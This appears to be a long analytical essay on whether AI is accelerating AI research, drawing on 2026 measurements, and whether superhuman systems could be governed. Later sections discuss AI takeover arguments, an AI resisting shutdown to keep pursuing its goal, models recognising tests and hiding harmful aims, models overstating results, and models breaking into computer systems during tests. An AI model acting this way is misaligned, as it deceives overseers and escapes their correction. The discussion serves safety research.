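Progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning, while the number of wins hardly rises after the second year, even though all three columns describe the same games. Anyone who claims that AI progress is accelerating or has diminishing returns therefore needs a reason to prefer one measure. For an intelligence explosion, the most relevant measure would be how much better a system is at AI research.

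Some conclusions about growth remain true when the scale changes. For example, if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale can be slower on another. A capability that grows as e^(t²) eventually overtakes every exponential, while its logarithm grows only as t².

A measure can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. If a system fails once in 100 hours, then once in 10,000 hours and finally never, this measure goes to infinity while the share of correct answers rises to 100%, and the system might still be able to do only one thing. Ord compares this to an infinity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to come from their choice of coordinates.

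METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, has a similar property. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of computer work in the test. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

### Where intelligence might reach a ceiling

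Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion:

- Intelligence itself: even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- Intelligence per unit of resources: the Solar System has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and spreading further would be slow.
- The type of hardware: the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
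- The type of algorithm: the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other method using the same computing power.
- Training data: much practical knowledge is hard to put into words, and AI may have no good way to acquire it.
- Earlier limits: flaws in the AI that starts the process may stop it before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

He warns that people often assume an explosion would continue to the first of these ceilings, and so picture the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If it stopped at one of the others, different explosions might produce systems with very different abilities.

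Genewein and colleagues also point to limits from physics and logic. For example, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish. But they admit that such limits rarely settle whether an ASI could do something specific, such as curing ageing. Many limits on computation concern the hardest cases, and approximate answers to ordinary cases are often good enough.

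The amount of room also varies by task. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better against a perfect opponent. Chess programs overtook the world champion in 1997 and kept improving for decades, so the best human players had been far from perfect play. It is unclear where persuasion or military strategy falls between these examples.

### The mathematics results of 2026

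Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that an important intellectual field has room above humans. In early August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that each solution cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried. Two days later, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

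On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. Counterexamples made up 21% of the results, so most required more than finding a single exception.

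One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a function closely connected with prime numbers lie on a particular line. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros lie within a strip around the line, and the paper showed that none lie in a quarter of that strip. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the hypothesis on 20 November. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

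It is harder to say whether AI is also superhuman at inventing concepts. Klainerman points out that mathematicians try to understand why theorems are true as well as prove them. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why with a theory that transformed algebra, and Abel's proof is now largely forgotten.

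The October results include some evidence of creativity. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described how OpenAI's model used one of his favourite techniques to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". The paper on the Riemann hypothesis included a new method, but presented its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. None of this is yet a theory like Galois's, though most human mathematicians never produce one either.

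Superhuman mathematics can also leave the rest of life unchanged for some time. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he was confident that some would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas.

### Epoch's test on real work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his tasks, and it failed all of them. By October Epoch had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met about 65% of the requirements on average.

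Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although it roughly tied with Fable on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

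A model can have a high average score and still produce no acceptable work. If a report has to meet ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, the model will meet all ten only about 14% of the time.

Mathematics differs from ordinary work partly in how much failures matter. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a little over 9%. That is an extraordinary success rate for open problems, where mathematicians lose little when an attempt fails and a computer can check many of the proofs. An employee who completed 9% of ordinary assignments would be useless, and someone would have to check all the work to find the 9% that was usable.

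Training may widen the gap. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that AI may stop improving on tasks where it can't. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks usually consist of easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests.

Epoch's test is small, and its staff judged the work by their own standards. The models are also improving quickly and may soon meet those standards on some tasks. But others have noticed similar weaknesses. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thought the finished website would have taken a person months. However, Fable's first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was childish. Fable identified neither problem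 until he pointed it out.

### Whether "human level" names a moment

It is usually possible to say when computers surpassed a particular group of people at a single task. They passed the best human chess player in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, and in 2026 they surpassed professional mathematicians at solving open problems. They have not yet met Epoch's standard for its employees. For intelligence in general, the passage from below human level to above it has already taken almost 30 years.

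The date also depends on which people AI is compared with. Mollick calls an AI general if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Genewein and colleagues require only median human performance on most cognitive tasks. There is a good case that AI had already met this lower standard by December 2026, since the median person could not do Epoch's work either. No available system comes close to Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI.

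The first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks, so a merely human-level system may never exist. The first two stages in Chalmers's sequence of human-level AI, AI+ and AI++ might therefore arrive together. An intelligence explosion could begin before AI reaches general human-level ability, since it depends mainly on skill at AI research.

Better tests could settle part of the question. Researchers could choose the tasks and the human comparison group in advance, give both sides the same time and tools, and publish the weakest results along with the average. They could then check whether a system's scores on familiar tasks predict how well it does at entirely new kinds of work. If so, a single scale is a useful approximation; otherwise, any claim that AI has reached human level should specify the task.

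Testing for room above humans is easiest where answers can be checked by computer or against real outcomes. Researchers could give AI more computing power and see whether its proofs or forecasts keep improving beyond the best human results. Judgement is harder to test, because people may not recognise a decision better than any they would have made. If an AI and a panel of scientists disagreed about which research to fund, it could take 20 years to find out which was right.

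## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

At the end of 2025, sceptics could still dismiss the intelligence explosion as something nobody had observed. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been "exactly zero instances" of it in the sixty years since Good's paper. El Louadi argued that no AI had kept improving itself without human help, that people had conceived every major architectural advance since 2023, and that progress had followed smooth scaling laws with no inflection point.

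El Louadi's claim about autonomous self-improvement still held a year later, since people still directed and supervised the work. The claim about smooth progress was weak even in 2025. El Louadi's graph of falling prediction error combined the growth of computing power with a known scaling law instead of plotting measured errors, so the line would have looked smooth even if real progress had sped up. Another graph showed annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, shrinking from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But the best models were already scoring around 90 out of 100, which left little room for improvement.

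Better data appeared in 2026 that are relevant to two assumptions behind the posthuman transition: that some route leads beyond human level, and that the transition is short. There is strong evidence that AI helps with AI research and fairly good evidence that progress has sped up. There is much less evidence that the speed-up compounds, with faster progress producing AI that speeds up progress further.

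### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This is a weakness because Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own work to better work by people.

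Even if the figure is right, it does not imply that research has doubled in speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require Claude to help people with much of the other 74%. The published figures span only half a year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

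Anthropic reported in a securities filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that faster coding could not raise code output this much if other work were a strict bottleneck. For example, if half of the work was not coding and every project needed both kinds in fixed proportions, output could at most double. Researchers must therefore be using code in new ways, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have had to think through. They may also be testing less promising ideas, so research output may have grown less than code output.

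AI has done much worse when working alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could invent one.

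In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

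These tests are small and demanding. Most human attempts to invent a better training method also fail, and Epoch compared the models with a human attempt that had succeeded. AI companies can use far more computing power for their own research than outside testers can.

The results are compatible with a large speed-up, because an AI that rarely has good ideas can still write code, run experiments and find bugs for a person who has them.

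### Measured progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about speed. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

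METR's main public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

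Part of the rise may also have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Training a larger model can produce such a jump even if research has not sped up. But a jump alone does not fit the data, so this interpretation still implies some acceleration, but less.

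METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

In late 2025, other causes probably did more to speed up AI progress than AI's help with research. Epoch AI observed that an earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A better training method can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

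Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Still, the result seems to have surprised METR's team, which Mowshowitz says had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. He also says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

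In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, close to the 1.97 that METR calculated from one of its main indicators.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

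### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons are easier for outsiders to examine because they cover public models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates them. The length of most tasks is based on how long skilled professionals take to complete them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the time a person would need, and the agent usually works several times faster.

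According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. That raises the yearly increase from 3.3-fold to tenfold. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

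The length of the longest tasks is uncertain. In METR's January 2026 version of the test, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. If estimators exaggerate how long difficult work takes, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This might explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons before 2025, but not the pace in 2026, when the best models were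 well past 30 minutes.

Performance on real research has lagged behind the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation itself, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon on a benchmark can do 27 hours of a researcher's job.

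### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the risk of helping competitors. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

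Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The results fit two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each equal reduction in loss requires a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

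Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that level from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new rate, instead of roughly three years at the old one. He thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027.

This record is the kind of measurement that El Louadi's graph lacked, and it contains an inflection. But a sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean that AI progress sped up sevenfold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in between, mostly through reasoning and training after pretraining. The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because pretraining had improved so little before.

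The cause of the bend is also unclear. Loss falls when a company trains a larger model on more data, so the bend could have appeared without AI doing any of the research. Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

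### Whether the speed-up compounds

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Suppose half of AI progress used to come from better software and half from more training compute, and training compute is still growing at its old rate. For the overall rate of progress to double, software has to improve three times as fast, because it must supply all of the increase. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour.

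If total progress is a times as fast as before, the labour required under these assumptions is:

(2a − 1)²

| Total progress compared with the old pace | Software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The squaring magnifies any error in the estimate of progress, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 becomes 1.4 to 23. Cotra allows for some of this uncertainty and arrives at roughly 4 to 9 times as much labour. She then raises the figure to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

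Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra thinks matches her estimate surprisingly well. But such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

Cotra's calculation estimates only how much help AI may be giving now, not how much more the next model will give. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

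Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now considers this link much stronger than he used to.
- More labour makes research faster. Progress doubled without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later.
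- Faster research produces more capable AI. He considers this link only a little stronger than before, since he thinks AI labour probably caused most of the speed-up.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that what happens afterwards "could go either way". He expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the speed-up never compounds. In that case, the transition to superintelligence would be shorter, though perhaps not abrupt.

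Klainerman would not take an intelligence explosion seriously until he saw a process of AI improvement that sustains itself without people. He accepts that AI can already improve parts of the machinery behind it. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train its own language model. But he considers this radically different from a self-sustaining process, just as making a cell's components is different from making a living cell.

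El Louadi's test also required autonomy, which a compounding speed-up does not need. If each model makes human researchers more productive, and this helps them build a still better model, progress can accelerate with people involved throughout. Their involvement limits the process only if the work they still do becomes a bottleneck. Acceleration may therefore be under way even if El Louadi and Klainerman are right that no AI improves itself autonomously.

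### Why a longer record may not settle it

Anthropic's index has about a year of faster growth behind it. If the pace did double, at least three continuations would have produced the same result so far. The table gives total progress in years at the old pace:

| Pace of progress | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles, then returns to the old pace | 2 | 3 | 4 |
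| Doubles once and stays there | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Doubles again every year | 2 | 6 | 14 |

Another year of data could distinguish these cases, but it could not show where growth ends. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows exponentially at first, towards a ceiling of either 1,000 or a million. When an unlimited exponential would have reached 10, the curve with the lower ceiling is at 9.9 and the other is at almost exactly 10, a difference of under 1%. METR's upper estimate for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, so its measurements could not have detected such a small gap.

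A total can also accelerate while each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic roughly tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold without either company speeding up. A broad capability index could accelerate in the same way if a skill that improves quickly, such as coding, came to dominate it.

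Measurements of the feedback loop itself would be more informative. For example, Ord has suggested that companies report the generation time, which is the time between one research model and its successor. As long as it kept falling, say from six months to three and then to six weeks, the loop would still be getting faster.

AI's share of research would also be more informative if outsiders measured it. Every few months, they could take a random sample of projects and record whether people or AI chose the question, designed the experiment and interpreted the result. A rise from 26% to 90% would matter much less if people still had to make every important decision and could make only a few each day.

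The most direct test would hold computing power fixed. A company could set aside a block of hardware and have successive models improve the same training process, each starting from its predecessor's best version. The software loop would be speeding up if each doubling in efficiency took less time than the last, and slowing down if each took longer, even if the company's products kept improving because it bought more hardware. Results from a small block might be misleading because, as Davidson notes, some algorithms may show their advantages only at a larger scale.

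## Whether vastly superhuman systems can be governed

Good wanted his ultraintelligent machine to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Institutions would also have to be able to slow or stop the development of stronger machines, because companies could build obedient systems faster than governments could respond to them. Even if people controlled both the machines and the pace of development, they might leave so many decisions to AI that they no longer determined their own future, and most people could be left without influence.

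### Why greater intelligence does not guarantee good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at working out how to reach a goal, so a superintelligent system might devote itself to curing diseases or to making paperclips.

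AIXI, the ideal agent in the theory of universal intelligence, seeks whatever its environment rewards. If someone changes what earns the reward, AIXI uses the same planning procedure to pursue the new aim just as competently.

Some philosophers object that a mind that fully understood morality would be moved to act on it. Bostrom replied that an agent might know every moral fact and still not care. Such an agent would still be able to outplan people, even if someone insisted that it was not truly intelligent.

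The thesis concerns what is possible and does not show that bad goals are likely. Bostrom combined it with the claim that an agent, whatever its final goal, can usually achieve more if it stays in operation, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable and acquires resources. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it would prove fewer theorems if it were.

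He also thought people could sometimes predict a superintelligence's goals, either because its designers had managed to give it particular goals or because it had inherited them from a human brain. An uploaded person would presumably start with human motives. Today's AI models also learn a great deal about human values from human text, but a model can understand those values without sharing them. The practical danger from the independence of intelligence and goals therefore depends on which goals training produces.

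### Yudkowsky and Soares's case that control would be lost

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their case has four main steps:

1. Nobody writes an AI model's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and developers cannot simply read its aims from those numbers.
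2. A system trained towards one target ends up wanting something else. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people came to enjoy sweetness and sex, then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.
3. Almost any goals that arose in this way would be easier to satisfy if the AI used the world's energy and matter for its own purposes instead of leaving them for people.
4. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict. Nobody can say exactly how, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess program without being able to predict its moves.

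Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers would get only one try. Developers can test an AI while it is too weak to take over, but their methods have to work on one that is strong enough to do so. If the methods failed at that point, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Someone who thought each step 90% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of disaster at about 66%. That is much less certain than the book's title implies, but far more risk than most people would accept. A person can therefore reject Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence and still support the ban they want.

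The comparison with evolution shows that a mismatch between target and result can happen, but not how large it would be in AI. Evolution could not inspect people's motives or correct them. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have a large advantage because they can examine and change every number in a neural network. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that seeing the numbers doesn't help developers much if they don't understand them.

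The claim about a single try depends partly on how abrupt the transition is. If AI improves in modest steps, each model is a fairly good test of the methods for the next, but experience with the earlier model may be of little help if AI improves a thousandfold between tests. Small steps reduce this problem but don't remove it, because even a gradual series would include a first system capable of taking over.

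### Why others expect alignment to keep up

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of an AI model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

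The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that careless developers could make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that competent operation and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence. Both men expect success with current models, so that success can't settle their disagreement.

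Many people who expect alignment to keep up with capabilities also expect AI to help with the research. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, run it on a lot of computing power, and use it to help align stronger systems. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible a year later, but the idea remains influential. If AI speeds up capability research, it might speed up safety research too.

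This plan needs each generation of AI to be trustworthy enough to work on the next. If each step has a 99% chance of success and nobody catches a failure afterwards, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is about 90% after ten steps and 61% after 50. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI involved in self-improvement could deliberately corrupt all its successors. People could reduce this risk by checking the work at each step, if they were able to judge it.

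### Judging work beyond the judge's ability

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding answers that human graders approve or that pass automated tests. This works when these checks can separate good answers from bad ones. If a task is too hard to check reliably, training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a correct one. A model can then become better at winning approval without becoming more honest or more useful. Safety research done by AI has the same problem, since people would have to decide whether to trust a proposed method for aligning a system more capable than themselves.

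Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. A computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found, which is why people can rely on many of the mathematical results of 2026. Few practical decisions come with such a proof. If a superhuman adviser recommended a new banking law, experts could look for errors in its reasoning, but they might learn only years later whether the law had made crises more likely.

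In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed extending people's judgement by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. In an idealised mathematical version, a judge with limited time could verify only answers with short proofs if there were no debate. Debate would let the same judge settle a class of problems that theorists believe to be much larger.

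They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose which pixels to reveal, it identified 88.9%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but AI systems arguing about economic policy could mislead a judge in many ways.

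OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns tried a different method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed roughly as well as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which was better than the weaker model but worse than GPT-4 could have done if trained on correct answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, a task closer to the judgements that alignment requires.

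Another problem with testing is that a pass is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has harmful hidden aims. A harmless model passes their test 95% of the time, and a harmful one that does not recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of harmful aims from 10% to about 2%. But if a harmful model recognises the test 90% of the time and then behaves like a harmless one, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%.

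In a March review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken alignment tests. Researchers might overcome this problem if they could read a model's aims from its internal workings. Without such a method, tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

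In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, and that it was very unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment present in all settings. It acknowledged that it might be wrong about hidden capabilities, that behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

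Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the new report.

In October, three METR researchers assessed the argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

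The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to the company's comments.

A low estimate of catastrophic risk offers little reassurance about superintelligence if it rests on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a model is safe whatever its aims, but that protection weakens with each gain in capability. In 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of these cases. People were able to investigate and respond to these failures, but they might not be able to do so after a similar failure by a vastly superhuman system.

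Alignment may still be possible, but in late 2026 the best outside evidence about a leading developer did not show that it had a reliable method for aligning its models once their capabilities were no longer limited.

### Why the speed of development matters

If AI capabilities stopped improving for a decade, researchers could study existing models, and governments could learn how to regulate them. A feedback loop in which AI builds better AI would leave less time for both. Ord gives several reasons why this would increase the danger:

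- Capabilities would probably improve faster than safety research, discussion inside companies and society's ability to respond.
- Each new model would be a larger advance on the last, so society could not learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems first.
- A developer that was a few months ahead would have a much larger advantage, so one company or country might take control of everything.

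Suppose regulators need a year to understand a new generation of AI well enough to regulate it. They can keep up if a new generation comes out every year, but if one comes out every three months, companies will have released eight after two years and regulators will understand only two.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* to illustrate the difference in speed between AI and political institutions. It compares AI to the quick hobbits and political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

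Ord lists possible responses, including careful monitoring, limits on how much capabilities may increase per month, mandatory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some forms of self-improvement. Most of these slow the process without ending it for good, so they avoid some of the difficulties of a permanent ban.

### Amodei's waiting period

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for improving capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast".

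In the second essay, in November, he proposed federal legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit the models to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The legislation would also limit the speed of self-improvement and let the government block training or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk.

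The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible, and that any company that did it would be acting dangerously.

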